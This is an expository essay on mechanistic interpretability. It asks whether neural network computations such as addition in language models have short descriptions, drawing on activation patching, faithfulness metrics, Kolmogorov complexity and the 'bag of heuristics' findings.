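# Neural network computations that resist short symbolic description

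## What it means for a network's computation to have a short description

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody specifies how the trained network should do a sum or complete a sentence, and engineers who can print out every weight usually cannot say how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the weights and from the numbers that appear inside the network as it runs. They break the network into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposals, a process that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares to taking apart an engine.

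Many researchers hope to describe a network's computation with something like a short computer program, but in several well-studied cases they have found less familiar structures. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces the arithmetic of language models to a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that the models represent numbers on a helix, and researchers who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters found that it represents the count along a curve. Perhaps no short program describes these computations, or perhaps one does, in terms the researchers did not think to try. To tell which is true, we need to be careful about what we are describing and what counts as short.

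### How a transformer works

The transformer, the type of network used in current language models, takes in text as pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it receives 47 as one input rather than as two separate digits.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. One block of the stack therefore amounts to

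new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. In the prompt "47 + 38 =" the answer has to come after the equals sign, so some heads must carry information about 47 and 38 to that position. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to sample the next token.

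Elhage and colleagues point out that this design lets one rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get exactly the same outputs. So the coordinates in which a computer stores the vector have no special standing, and whoever describes the network has to decide which directions to treat as variables.

### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. Researchers mostly find circuits by activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from a different input. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second, replacing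 the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding one from the first run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can detect. Patching between two English prompts that differ only in the landmark they name shows where the model handles the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the components that track the language. They also separate two tests that are easy to confuse. Patching an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching from a failing run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. If the output requires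 two components at once, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and disrupting only one has no effect.

Nikankin and colleagues used the method on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", patching in activations from an unrelated sum such as "21 + 17 =" and measuring how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. Very few attention heads mattered. The MLPs in the middle and late layers mattered a good deal, at the last position. To check the resulting circuit, they replaced every component outside it with its average activation over arithmetic prompts and calculated

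faithfulness = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_full − S_none),

where S is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone, the model with every component averaged out, and the intact model. For Llama 3 8B the circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four arithmetic operations.

That high score comes from a fairly specific test. Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the score doesn't cover its mistakes. The test also identifies which parts of the network produce the answers, but not what those parts compute. The score depends, too, on how researchers switch off the other parts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six separate choices in that procedure and compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices. Small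 changes often had a large effect on the scores. Faithfulness, meaning how closely a description matches a network's behaviour and its internal causes, is always relative to a measure and a set of inputs. Because the complete network is perfectly faithful to itself, a faithfulness score is informative only alongside the size of the description being scored.

### Length depends on the primitives

Every description uses a primitive set, which is a set of basic operations and variables, such as "add", "compare" or "remainder after division by 10". The description length is the size of a description written with that set.

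If the only available operation is to look up a pair of numbers, a description of addition for whole numbers from 0 to 99 is a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 answers. If other operations can split a number into digits, look up a pair of digits, and join digits together, a table of 10 × 10 = 100 entries and a few lines of instructions can reproduce all those answers. Each entry gives a digit to write and a carry of 0 or 1. For 47 + 38, the entry for 7 and 8 gives 5 with a carry of 1. The entry for 4 and 3 gives 7, and the entry for 7 and 1 then adds the carry to give 8, so the answer is 85. If the tens column produces a carry, it becomes the hundreds digit.

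The length of a description depends on the primitives it uses. With "add one" and "repeat", we can describe addition without a table, as adding one to the first number repeatedly, where the second number is how many times to repeat. This description is very short but slow to run, which shows that length and running time are separate. With "add" as a primitive, the description is one word, but we still have to define "add", and anyone can make a description as short as they like by not counting the definitions.

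The same dependence holds for algorithms as well as tables. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, formally defines an algorithm as a graph of steps labelled with operations on some chosen kind of data, so the operations are part of the algorithm. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes six lines when written with subtraction, because it needs a loop inside a loop. If a "remainder" operation is available, the method doesn't need the inner loop and takes four lines.

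A description's length also depends on which inputs it has to cover. For numbers from 0 to 9, the full table and the digit table are the same 100 entries, so the digit method is no shorter. For numbers from 0 to 999, the full table grows to a million entries while the digit table stays at 100. If researchers test a network only on small numbers, they may therefore have little reason to prefer one description over the other.

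The length of a description also depends on how accurate it must be. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, and two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, got 80.5% and 77.2%. The digit method describes addition perfectly, but it disagrees with GPT-J on about 1,950 sums. A description that matched GPT-J exactly would also need those exceptions, and a list of them would be almost twenty times as long as the digit table. The exceptions may follow a pattern that would shorten the list, since all three models do worse on larger numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list has only about 200 entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take up the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision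 must also be given. A short program here means a description much smaller than the network, or than a table of its answers, that reproduces to a stated accuracy what the network does.

### Task, algorithm and implementation

A network's "computation" can mean at least three things, and any one of them could have a short description while the others lack one. It can mean the task, which is the problem the network solves; the algorithm, which is the series of steps and intermediate results between input and output; or the implementation, which is how particular weights and activations carry out those steps. This division goes back to the vision scientist David Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models and includes activation patching among the tools for studying implementation.

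Addition is a task with a very short description, but a network that adds may not use a short algorithm, because it might have memorised the 10,000 answers. Even a short algorithm can have a complicated implementation. Two networks could both follow the digit method, with one holding the carry in a single neuron and the other spreading it over a thousand. Anyone with the weights can list every multiplication a network performs, but the list is enormous, and researchers want a shorter account of how those operations carry out an algorithm.

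Confusing the levels can cause disagreements that are partly about wording. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes to this confusion much of the dispute over whether different small networks learn the same method for modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. It proposes a more abstract description that covers networks with different circuits. Seiller's two versions of Euclid's method show how one description can do this. Any program that follows the subtraction version also follows the more abstract remainder version, but the remainder version also fits programs that find remainders in other ways, because it doesn't specify how to find them.

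The levels also require different evidence. Agreement on outputs is evidence about the task. The digit method gives the same answer as Llama 3.1 8B on about 98% of sums, but this alone is no reason to think that the model computes carries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Patching can test the second kind. Suppose a researcher believes that certain activations hold the carry. While the model computes 47 + 38, the researcher replaces them with the corresponding activations from 41 + 32, where the units produce no carry. If the belief is right, the model should now answer 75 instead of 85.

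A symbolic description may therefore state a network's task correctly but misdescribe its algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that, for both people and networks, symbols can be the best way to state the problem being solved even if the underlying processes are not symbolic. For example, it may be accurate to say that a language model "does addition" without describing its algorithm at all.

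### Two readings and a remainder

The first reading of the puzzling findings is that researchers have found no short program because none exists. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues this from the size of the models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. The article argues that if the kilobyte captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller in the first place. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) based a similar argument on compressibility, noting that researchers could not readily shrink photograph-classifying networks below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

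The argument is stronger for whole models than for single abilities. Everything a language model has learned about the world almost certainly won't fit in a paragraph. A procedure for addition does fit, though the model may add in a way that takes longer to describe. The argument also treats "short" as if it meant "understandable". Compressing a terabyte a thousandfold still leaves a gigabyte, which is too long for a person to read. And when attempts to compress a network further fail, a shorter description may still exist that the methods tried so far did not find.

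The other reading is that our vocabulary is inadequate. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose new words for the machines' concepts. They concede that existing words could probably describe any such concept, but only at length, as someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house afresh each time. Such descriptions have the same problem as the 10,000-entry table, which is their length. They cite an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of these concepts. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer whose method for modular addition researchers understood only in retrospect. The method was based on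 Fourier transforms, which break a quantity into periodic waves. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their categories of numerical rule by human judgement, and that a method without that bias might divide the neurons differently.

Still, the premise about differing concepts is unproven, and a few successes do not show that a suitable vocabulary always exists. Even if one exists, it might not help people understand the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien concepts" if they matter to a model's computation but no explanation could make them comprehensible to people. They conjecture that important alien concepts are rare, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this.

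A third possibility is that a short description covers only part of the computation, as the digit method does when it fails to account for GPT-J's 1,950 wrong answers. The remainder might be noise from imperfect training, a second mechanism alongside the first, or many special cases with no common pattern. Its size is a poor guide to its importance. AI Frontiers objects to compressed explanations because they omit rare cases, where it expects many of the risks to lie. How much remainder is tolerable depends on what the description is for. An account that fails on one sum in fifty may be good enough for nudging a model's behaviour, but not for guaranteeing every answer.

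## What theory and general argument can establish about the shortest description

Anyone can shorten a description by leaving out the definitions of its primitives, so the claim that a network has no short program needs a measure of length that does not depend heavily on the choice of primitives. Algorithmic information theory, which dates from the 1960s, provides a measure that changes by at most a constant when the description language changes. Its main results limit the claims that either reading of the evidence can support, and they expose gaps in several general arguments about whether people can ever describe neural networks briefly.

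### Kolmogorov complexity and the cost of new primitives

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A file of weights is a string of bits, and so is a table of a network's answers. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, defines the measure through decompression. Let U be an algorithm that turns one string into another. Then

K_U(x) = the smallest |y| such that U(y) = x,

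where |y| is the number of bits in y. Here U acts as a programming language and y as a program in that language, which may run for any length of time. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because "print 01 500,000 times" reproduces them.

The value depends on the language U, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. Shen derives the theorem from the idea of a self-extracting archive, a file that contains both compressed data and the program that unpacks it. Take any other language V, and let v be a program in U that runs programs written in V. In effect v is a dictionary that defines the terms of V in the terms of U. If y is the shortest description of x in V, then v followed by y is a description of x in U, and its length is |v| + |y|. Therefore

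K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c = |v|.

The constant c is the length of the dictionary, and it is the same for every x. The proof requires U to be universal, meaning that it can run any program in any other language once it has the dictionary. If V is universal too, the argument works in both directions, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant.

Addition shows how the choice of primitives affects program length. Adding digit by digit requires a table of 100 entries, each with four bits for a digit and one for a carry, for a total of 500 bits. The instructions might take another 500. In a language with "add" built in, a program for addition might take 10 bits to name the operation. Without it, the program would take 1,010 bits because it must first define "add". The total length is the same in both cases, since the first language's dictionary contains the other 1,000 bits.

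If a description uses addition in fifty places, writing out the method each time takes 50,000 bits, while defining it once and naming it fifty times takes 1,500. The definition already saves space at the second use, when the total is 1,020 bits instead of 2,000. Likewise, less familiar primitives such as "rotate" shorten a complete description only if it uses them repeatedly.

A poor vocabulary can explain why researchers miss a short program, but no vocabulary can compress an incompressible computation. Suppose researchers can't find a short description of a network in their usual terms, and someone then finds new terms that make the description short. If it stays short with the definitions included, a short program already existed in the old language, with the new terms as subroutines, and the researchers had not found it. If it is short only without the definitions, the missing length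 is in the definitions.

That conclusion holds only for universal languages, and researchers often use much weaker ones. If lookup is the only operation, no definition can shorten the 10,000-entry table for addition. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons using a fixed list of categories of numerical pattern, which can't be used to build new categories. Moving from a list like this to a richer language can shorten a description by any amount.

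The constant c can also be large. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the theorem sets no upper limit on it, which matters most for short strings. A one-megabyte dictionary is negligible next to Llama 3.1 8B, whose roughly 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, but it is far larger than a 1,000-bit description of addition. One could even invent a language in which a single bit prints all of Llama 3.1 8B, but its dictionary would be at least as long as the shortest description of the model. A similar problem arises when researchers put no restrictions on the alignment map, the function that specifies which activations represent which variables, because the map can then do the computation itself.

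It also matters whether one is trying to compress a network's weights or its answers. Shen proves that if a program computes one string from another, the result is at most a constant more complex than the source. A network's answers are computed from its weights, so a short program for the weights gives a short program for the answers. But the weights can become more complex while the answers stay the same. Elhage and colleagues describe how to rotate the residual stream without changing the network's answers, and if the rotation is chosen at random, the new weights take longer to describe. A long minimum description of the weights therefore does not prove that the behaviour is complex.

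### Why trained weights are not like random strings

A counting argument shows that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so the n-bit strings cannot all have shorter descriptions. Fewer than 2^(n−c) descriptions are shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* notes that at least half of all strings can be shortened by no more than one bit, and at least three quarters by no more than two. The same argument shows that no lossless program can shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size, an example Shen raises in a footnote.

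The counting argument applies to behaviour as well as to files. A network's yes-or-no answers to 10,000 questions form a string of 10,000 bits, and fewer than one in 2^100 of such strings has a description shorter than 9,900 bits. If training produced one of these strings at random, it would almost certainly have no short description.

But training is a procedure, and its result inherits a description from it. If someone can repeat a training run exactly, the code, the data and the random seed together determine the final weights w, so

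K(w) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + c.

The starting weights look random, but a small program can generate as many of them as the network needs from a short seed.

Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) illustrates this principle by compressing a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes with a 163-million-parameter transformer that keeps learning as it reads the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the archive includes only the decoder, the compressed text and a much smaller starting model of 4.33 megabytes, not the final weights. Those weights would take up 326 megabytes at two bytes each, so the archive is also a description of them at about a third of their size. However, this description doesn't explain how the transformer predicts the next word.

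The bound is usually useless for a large language model, because the training text takes up more space than the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more general reason to expect some compressibility. Training data come from a world with regularities, such as the motion of a pendulum, which can be reproduced from an equation and a starting position. Networks generalise to the extent that they learn these regularities, whereas a network trained on randomised data may memorise but never generalises. If a network correctly answers sums it never saw in training, those answers share a pattern with the ones it did see. The network may also do things the pattern doesn't cover, and it may compute its answers without following the pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a model may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics.

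### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Writing down a short program and running it proves that one exists. For example, a table of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested takes 80,000 bits, at eight bits per answer. A shorter description consists of the digit method, which takes about 1,000 bits, and a list of the roughly 200 sums the model gets wrong. Identifying those sums takes about 1,400 bits, and recording the wrong answers takes another 1,600 if each fits in eight bits. The total is about 4,000 bits, a twentieth of the table. The same kind of description for GPT-J still takes about 24,000 bits, because GPT-J makes almost ten times as many mistakes.

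Each of these figures is an upper bound, and a shorter description could exist. Trying every program in order of length until one prints the table is not a reliable way to find the shortest, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them. While a short candidate is still running, nobody can be sure whether it will print the table or run forever.

No cleverer method gets around this, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose some program P could calculate it. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, use P to find each one's complexity, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds m. Apart from P and a few lines of instructions, this program contains only the number m, which takes about log₂ m bits to write. If P takes 100,000 bits and m is a million, the second program takes little more than 100,000 bits, yet it prints a string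 whose shortest program is supposed to exceed a million bits. If P is longer, a larger m gives the same contradiction. Shen compares the proof to the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest natural number that cannot be defined in twelve English words", a phrase that itself defines the number in twelve words.

One can still approach the true value from above by running all the short programs for a fixed number of steps, noting the shortest that has printed the string, and repeating with more steps. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the correct value, but nothing indicates when. Similarly, a researcher with a 4,000-bit description of Llama's sums cannot tell whether it is the shortest.

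Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematical proof has a similar limit. Any formal theory that proves only true statements has a constant L such that it never proves "K(x) > n" for any n above L. If it did, a program could list the theory's theorems until it found one of the form "K(x) > n", with n larger than the program's own length, and then print x. But that program would be a description of x shorter than n bits, so the theorem would be false.

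Shen roughly estimates that L is at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, for most natural choices of theory and language. A string recording the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000 bits, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that it does, or that Llama's 16-gigabyte weights file has no description of 12.5 kilobytes.

A counting argument shows that a long sequence of coin tosses almost certainly has no short description. This argument doesn't apply to a trained network's weights, because training did not draw them at random. The belief that a particular trained network has no short program therefore has to rest on weaker evidence, such as failed searches or comparisons with other tasks.

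The shortest description can be computed, however, if every program in the language is certain to stop, because one can run all the programs up to a given length and see whether any of them works. Shen notes that such a language has a computable complexity function and so can't be among the optimal languages to which the invariance theorem applies. Restricting descriptions to such a language may lose little, since a transformer also stops after a fixed number of operations for each token.

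Exhaustive search can prove that no program in a small language matches a network accurately enough, but the result applies only to that language and that maximum program length. Suppose a language has 20 primitives and its programs are sequences of up to six of them. A computer could run every one of the roughly 67 million programs on all 10,000 sums. If none agrees with the network on at least 98% of the sums, no program in the language is accurate enough. Adding one primitive creates about 23 million more programs that the search did not cover. Raising the limit from six primitives to twelve gives more than 4 quadrillion programs, and a search through every possible kilobyte of code would have 2^8,000 candidates.

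### Short training code and a long trained network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) argue that people should look for short descriptions in the training procedure instead of the trained network. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines and adapt them to new problems. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know no one who feels they grasp how it works.

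The conditional complexity K(w | data) is the length of the shortest program that produces the weights w when given the data as input. For trained weights, it is at most the length of the training code and random seed, plus a constant. K(w), the length of the shortest program that produces w without being given the data, may be far larger. Lillicrap and Kording think that most of what a capable network contains comes from the data, and that the data don't compress well. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a red one features in a famous song. No general principle yields those facts, and people have similar knowledge about thousands of other categories.

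Lillicrap and Kording also compare two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position at a glance. They expect the useful rules to have a heavy tail, meaning that however many are written down, the rest could still improve play a lot, and a compressed approximation would then play badly.

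However, the number of possible games is a poor guide to the length of the shortest description. In Nim, where players take objects from heaps, a short calculation on the binary digits of the heap sizes gives the winning move, however large the heaps are. Go also has a short program for perfect play, which tries every continuation to the end. That program would never finish in practice, and Go may have no program that is both short and fast.

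The shortest description of a trained network may be the instructions for training it again. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, is an especially clear example. It learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, so the rules, the training code and a random seed would be enough to reproduce its weights if the run were repeated exactly. Those weights therefore have a short description by Kolmogorov's measure, but that description doesn't explain to a chess player why the program prefers one move to another.

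Many neuroscientists hope for a compact description of what the finished system does, like the one physicists have for a gas. Physicists can predict much of a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. They accept that simplified descriptions can be useful for some purposes, and they don't rule out an "intermediate language" for trained networks. Their test for such a language is that engineers should be able to use it to write a strong image classifier or Go player without any training.

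The balloon argument is much weaker for arithmetic than for general knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording say that people should be good at modelling systems in domains where the world is simple, and cite the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. Adding two numbers and counting characters are also simple, so their argument gives no reason to expect that networks' computations for these tasks need long descriptions. They also suggest that researchers might look for a proof that nobody can meaningfully understand a network trained on complex tasks. Chaitin's theorem makes a proof based on overall description length unpromising, but a proof about a restricted description language remains possible.

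### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a finished model is far too large for a paragraph to explain. They cite a 2018 remark by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. This is reasonable evidence, since programmers spent decades looking for such rules. But it depends on a short rule being easy to find, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program even when one exists.

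Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to weather systems and organisms, which scientists don't study particle by particle. They recommend describing patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. They argue partly that a model often keeps most of its behaviour after losing entire layers. If so, the full set of weights is longer than it needs to be to produce that behaviour, and terabytes of weights are weaker evidence that the shortest description is long. They would give up some detail to use a different set of primitives, directions in activation space.

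Their other argument is based on the record of interpretability research. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the same components accounted for less of the model's performance. This is a good reason to distrust the researchers' description, but a better description could still exist.

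Even very small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of them that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has trained on simple tasks. One reads ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest. It has 432 parameters, which would take up 1.7 kilobytes at 32 bits each, about as much as a page of text. Although the task and the complete list of weights are both short, the researchers still do not fully understand how the weights perform the task, despite substantial effort. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

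### New words for a model's concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim see language as the obstacle and treat interpretability as a communication problem. They want new words for both human and machine concepts. In their view, a good word sits at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. In terms of the invariance theorem, a definition must be used often enough to save at least as much length as it adds.

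They add that new words can guard against wishful interpretation. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. With such a familiar label, it is easy to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. A label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, is a reminder that where the two differ still has to be found out.

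Hewitt and colleagues argue that models with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and model concepts, in reply to the objection that the gap will close as models improve. They also doubt that a complete map of a model's circuits would be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of the worm.

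Their trial of the idea adds a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google. As with any token, the word's meaning for the model lies in its embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. The researchers freeze all the other weights and adjust only this vector E_w, using prompts x that contain the new word, each paired with a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

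choose E_w to minimise the average of L(x, y_c, y_r).

The loss L falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Prompts without the new word get the same treatment as before.

They trained three words. The first replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length requirements in their test with the ordinary word, and met them much more often with the new one. The second word was a request for variety. To test it, they had Gemma guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, which random guessing finds within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma kept answering 5 or 7, so even 100 tries would find the number only about 20% of the time. The new word raised its success rate substantially. The third, "good_M", was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer. When the researchers asked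 for extremely good_M answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for extremely "not good_M" answers. Gemma gave many of its lowest ratings to refusals, and it refused when asked for an extremely "not good_M" tiramisu recipe.

These words are short to type, but each is defined by an embedding. In a model whose vectors have 3,000 numbers of 16 bits each, an embedding takes up 6 kilobytes, much more than the sentence "write at least 600 words". The experiments show that a learned word can steer a model and sometimes reveal a preference, such as one against refusals. They don't show how the model counts words or judges quality. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and they place their learned words between a mechanistic account and a purely behavioural one.

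Researchers have also tried to learn a whole vocabulary from the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimates that replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's version typically made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thinks few people outside the field realised how much the autoencoders of the time left out, partly because papers reported it on a scale that made it look small.

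A newer proposal, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks, so researchers don't need a new vocabulary to describe it. Many researchers had given up on neurons after finding some with apparently unrelated functions, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to that model's design flaws and to weak tools. In networks with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The essay presents its claim about neurons as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds up, a description that lists millions of readable neurons one by one would be very long, and a short one is possible only if the neurons also combine according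 to a few general rules.

### Compressing the weights or the explanation

Participants in a discussion under Bushnaq's posts ask which length researchers should try to reduce. One compares interpretability to explaining a car to a 17th-century scholar. Describing every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla would not help much, because the scholar lacks a basic understanding of combustion engines. On this view, it is a mistake to treat the balance between a blueprint's length and its accuracy as the field's central problem.

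Someone who had worked on compact proofs, which guarantee a network's accuracy with less computation than testing every input, replied that an explanation has to compress the full record of the network running on every example in its training data, rather than its weights. That record is much longer. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, but a run on the four tokens of "47 + 38 =" takes roughly 32 billion multiplications, and all 10,000 sums take about 320 trillion. Someone could have a short program for the weights and still have to run the network each time to learn its answer.

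The same reply is more optimistic about the scholar. Once the scholar knows that a spark forms between two pieces of metal close enough together, and that petrol ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame description of the car would eventually show that it can move as it does. The remaining task would be to make the explanation simple enough for one person to grasp. For neural networks, people already have the equivalent building blocks, the arithmetic operations the computer performs.

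Both positions are compatible with the invariance theorem. Arithmetic operations are enough to define any concept a computation could require, so in principle researchers have all the vocabulary they need. But the theorem doesn't help them find a useful concept, such as that of an engine in a description of plates and cables, or recognise that it is useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between compression in general and explanation, which they regard as compression that helps someone understand. They note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They conjecture that networks that generalise use algorithms people can understand, and argue that mechanistic interpretability could not succeed without this assumption.

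Hilton proposes a way to measure an explanation together with what it leaves out. The Alignment Research Center treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance, derived from its structure instead of from test runs. For a network that chooses among ten options, a crude estimate before any analysis is 10% accuracy. If the network is almost always right, that estimate leaves much surprise, which the researchers measure in bits. A better estimate leaves less, but any surprising coincidence in the weights that it relies on also counts towards the total. The researchers consider a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. A network that training shaped heavily can therefore have a long explanation and still count as fully understood.

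Nobody has produced a complete account of this kind for a large language model, and two of the best-known teams no longer make one their main goal. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate model misbehavior and the concern that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. These are reasons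 to want results soon, and they would apply equally if a short description existed but would take many years to find.

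## Addition in language models described as a collection of rules

People know several short procedures for arithmetic, so researchers would have a fair chance of recognising one if a trained model followed it. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a procedure in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models rely on what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. Many neurons each fire for a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it, and the correct answer usually gets the highest total.

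### From the circuit to single neurons

Each prompt had two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. Activation patching identified a circuit in Llama 3 8B in which neurons in the first MLP layer add information about each number to that number's own token. For example, one neuron fires for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, with help from a few other heads that vary by operation. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, a simple classifier can extract the answer from the residual stream at that position, so the researchers focused on the MLPs in the second half of the model.

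Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in those layers one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. For each operation, the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness, which comes to 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers treated the four operations as four separate circuits.

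One example is the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. To find out what this neuron adds to the residual stream, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the neuron's output vector directly into scores for every token, as the model's final step would. The vector gives higher scores to the numbers from 150 to 180, so the neuron promotes 158 but also wrong answers such as 157 and 171.

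Other neurons have to separate 158 from its neighbours. Suppose that four rules each add one point to every number that fits them: numbers from 150 to 180, even numbers, numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158 gets four points. The number 168 gets three because its tens digit is 6, 153 because it is odd, and 258 because it is out of range. The real neurons add unequal amounts and many of their rules overlap, but the principle is the same.

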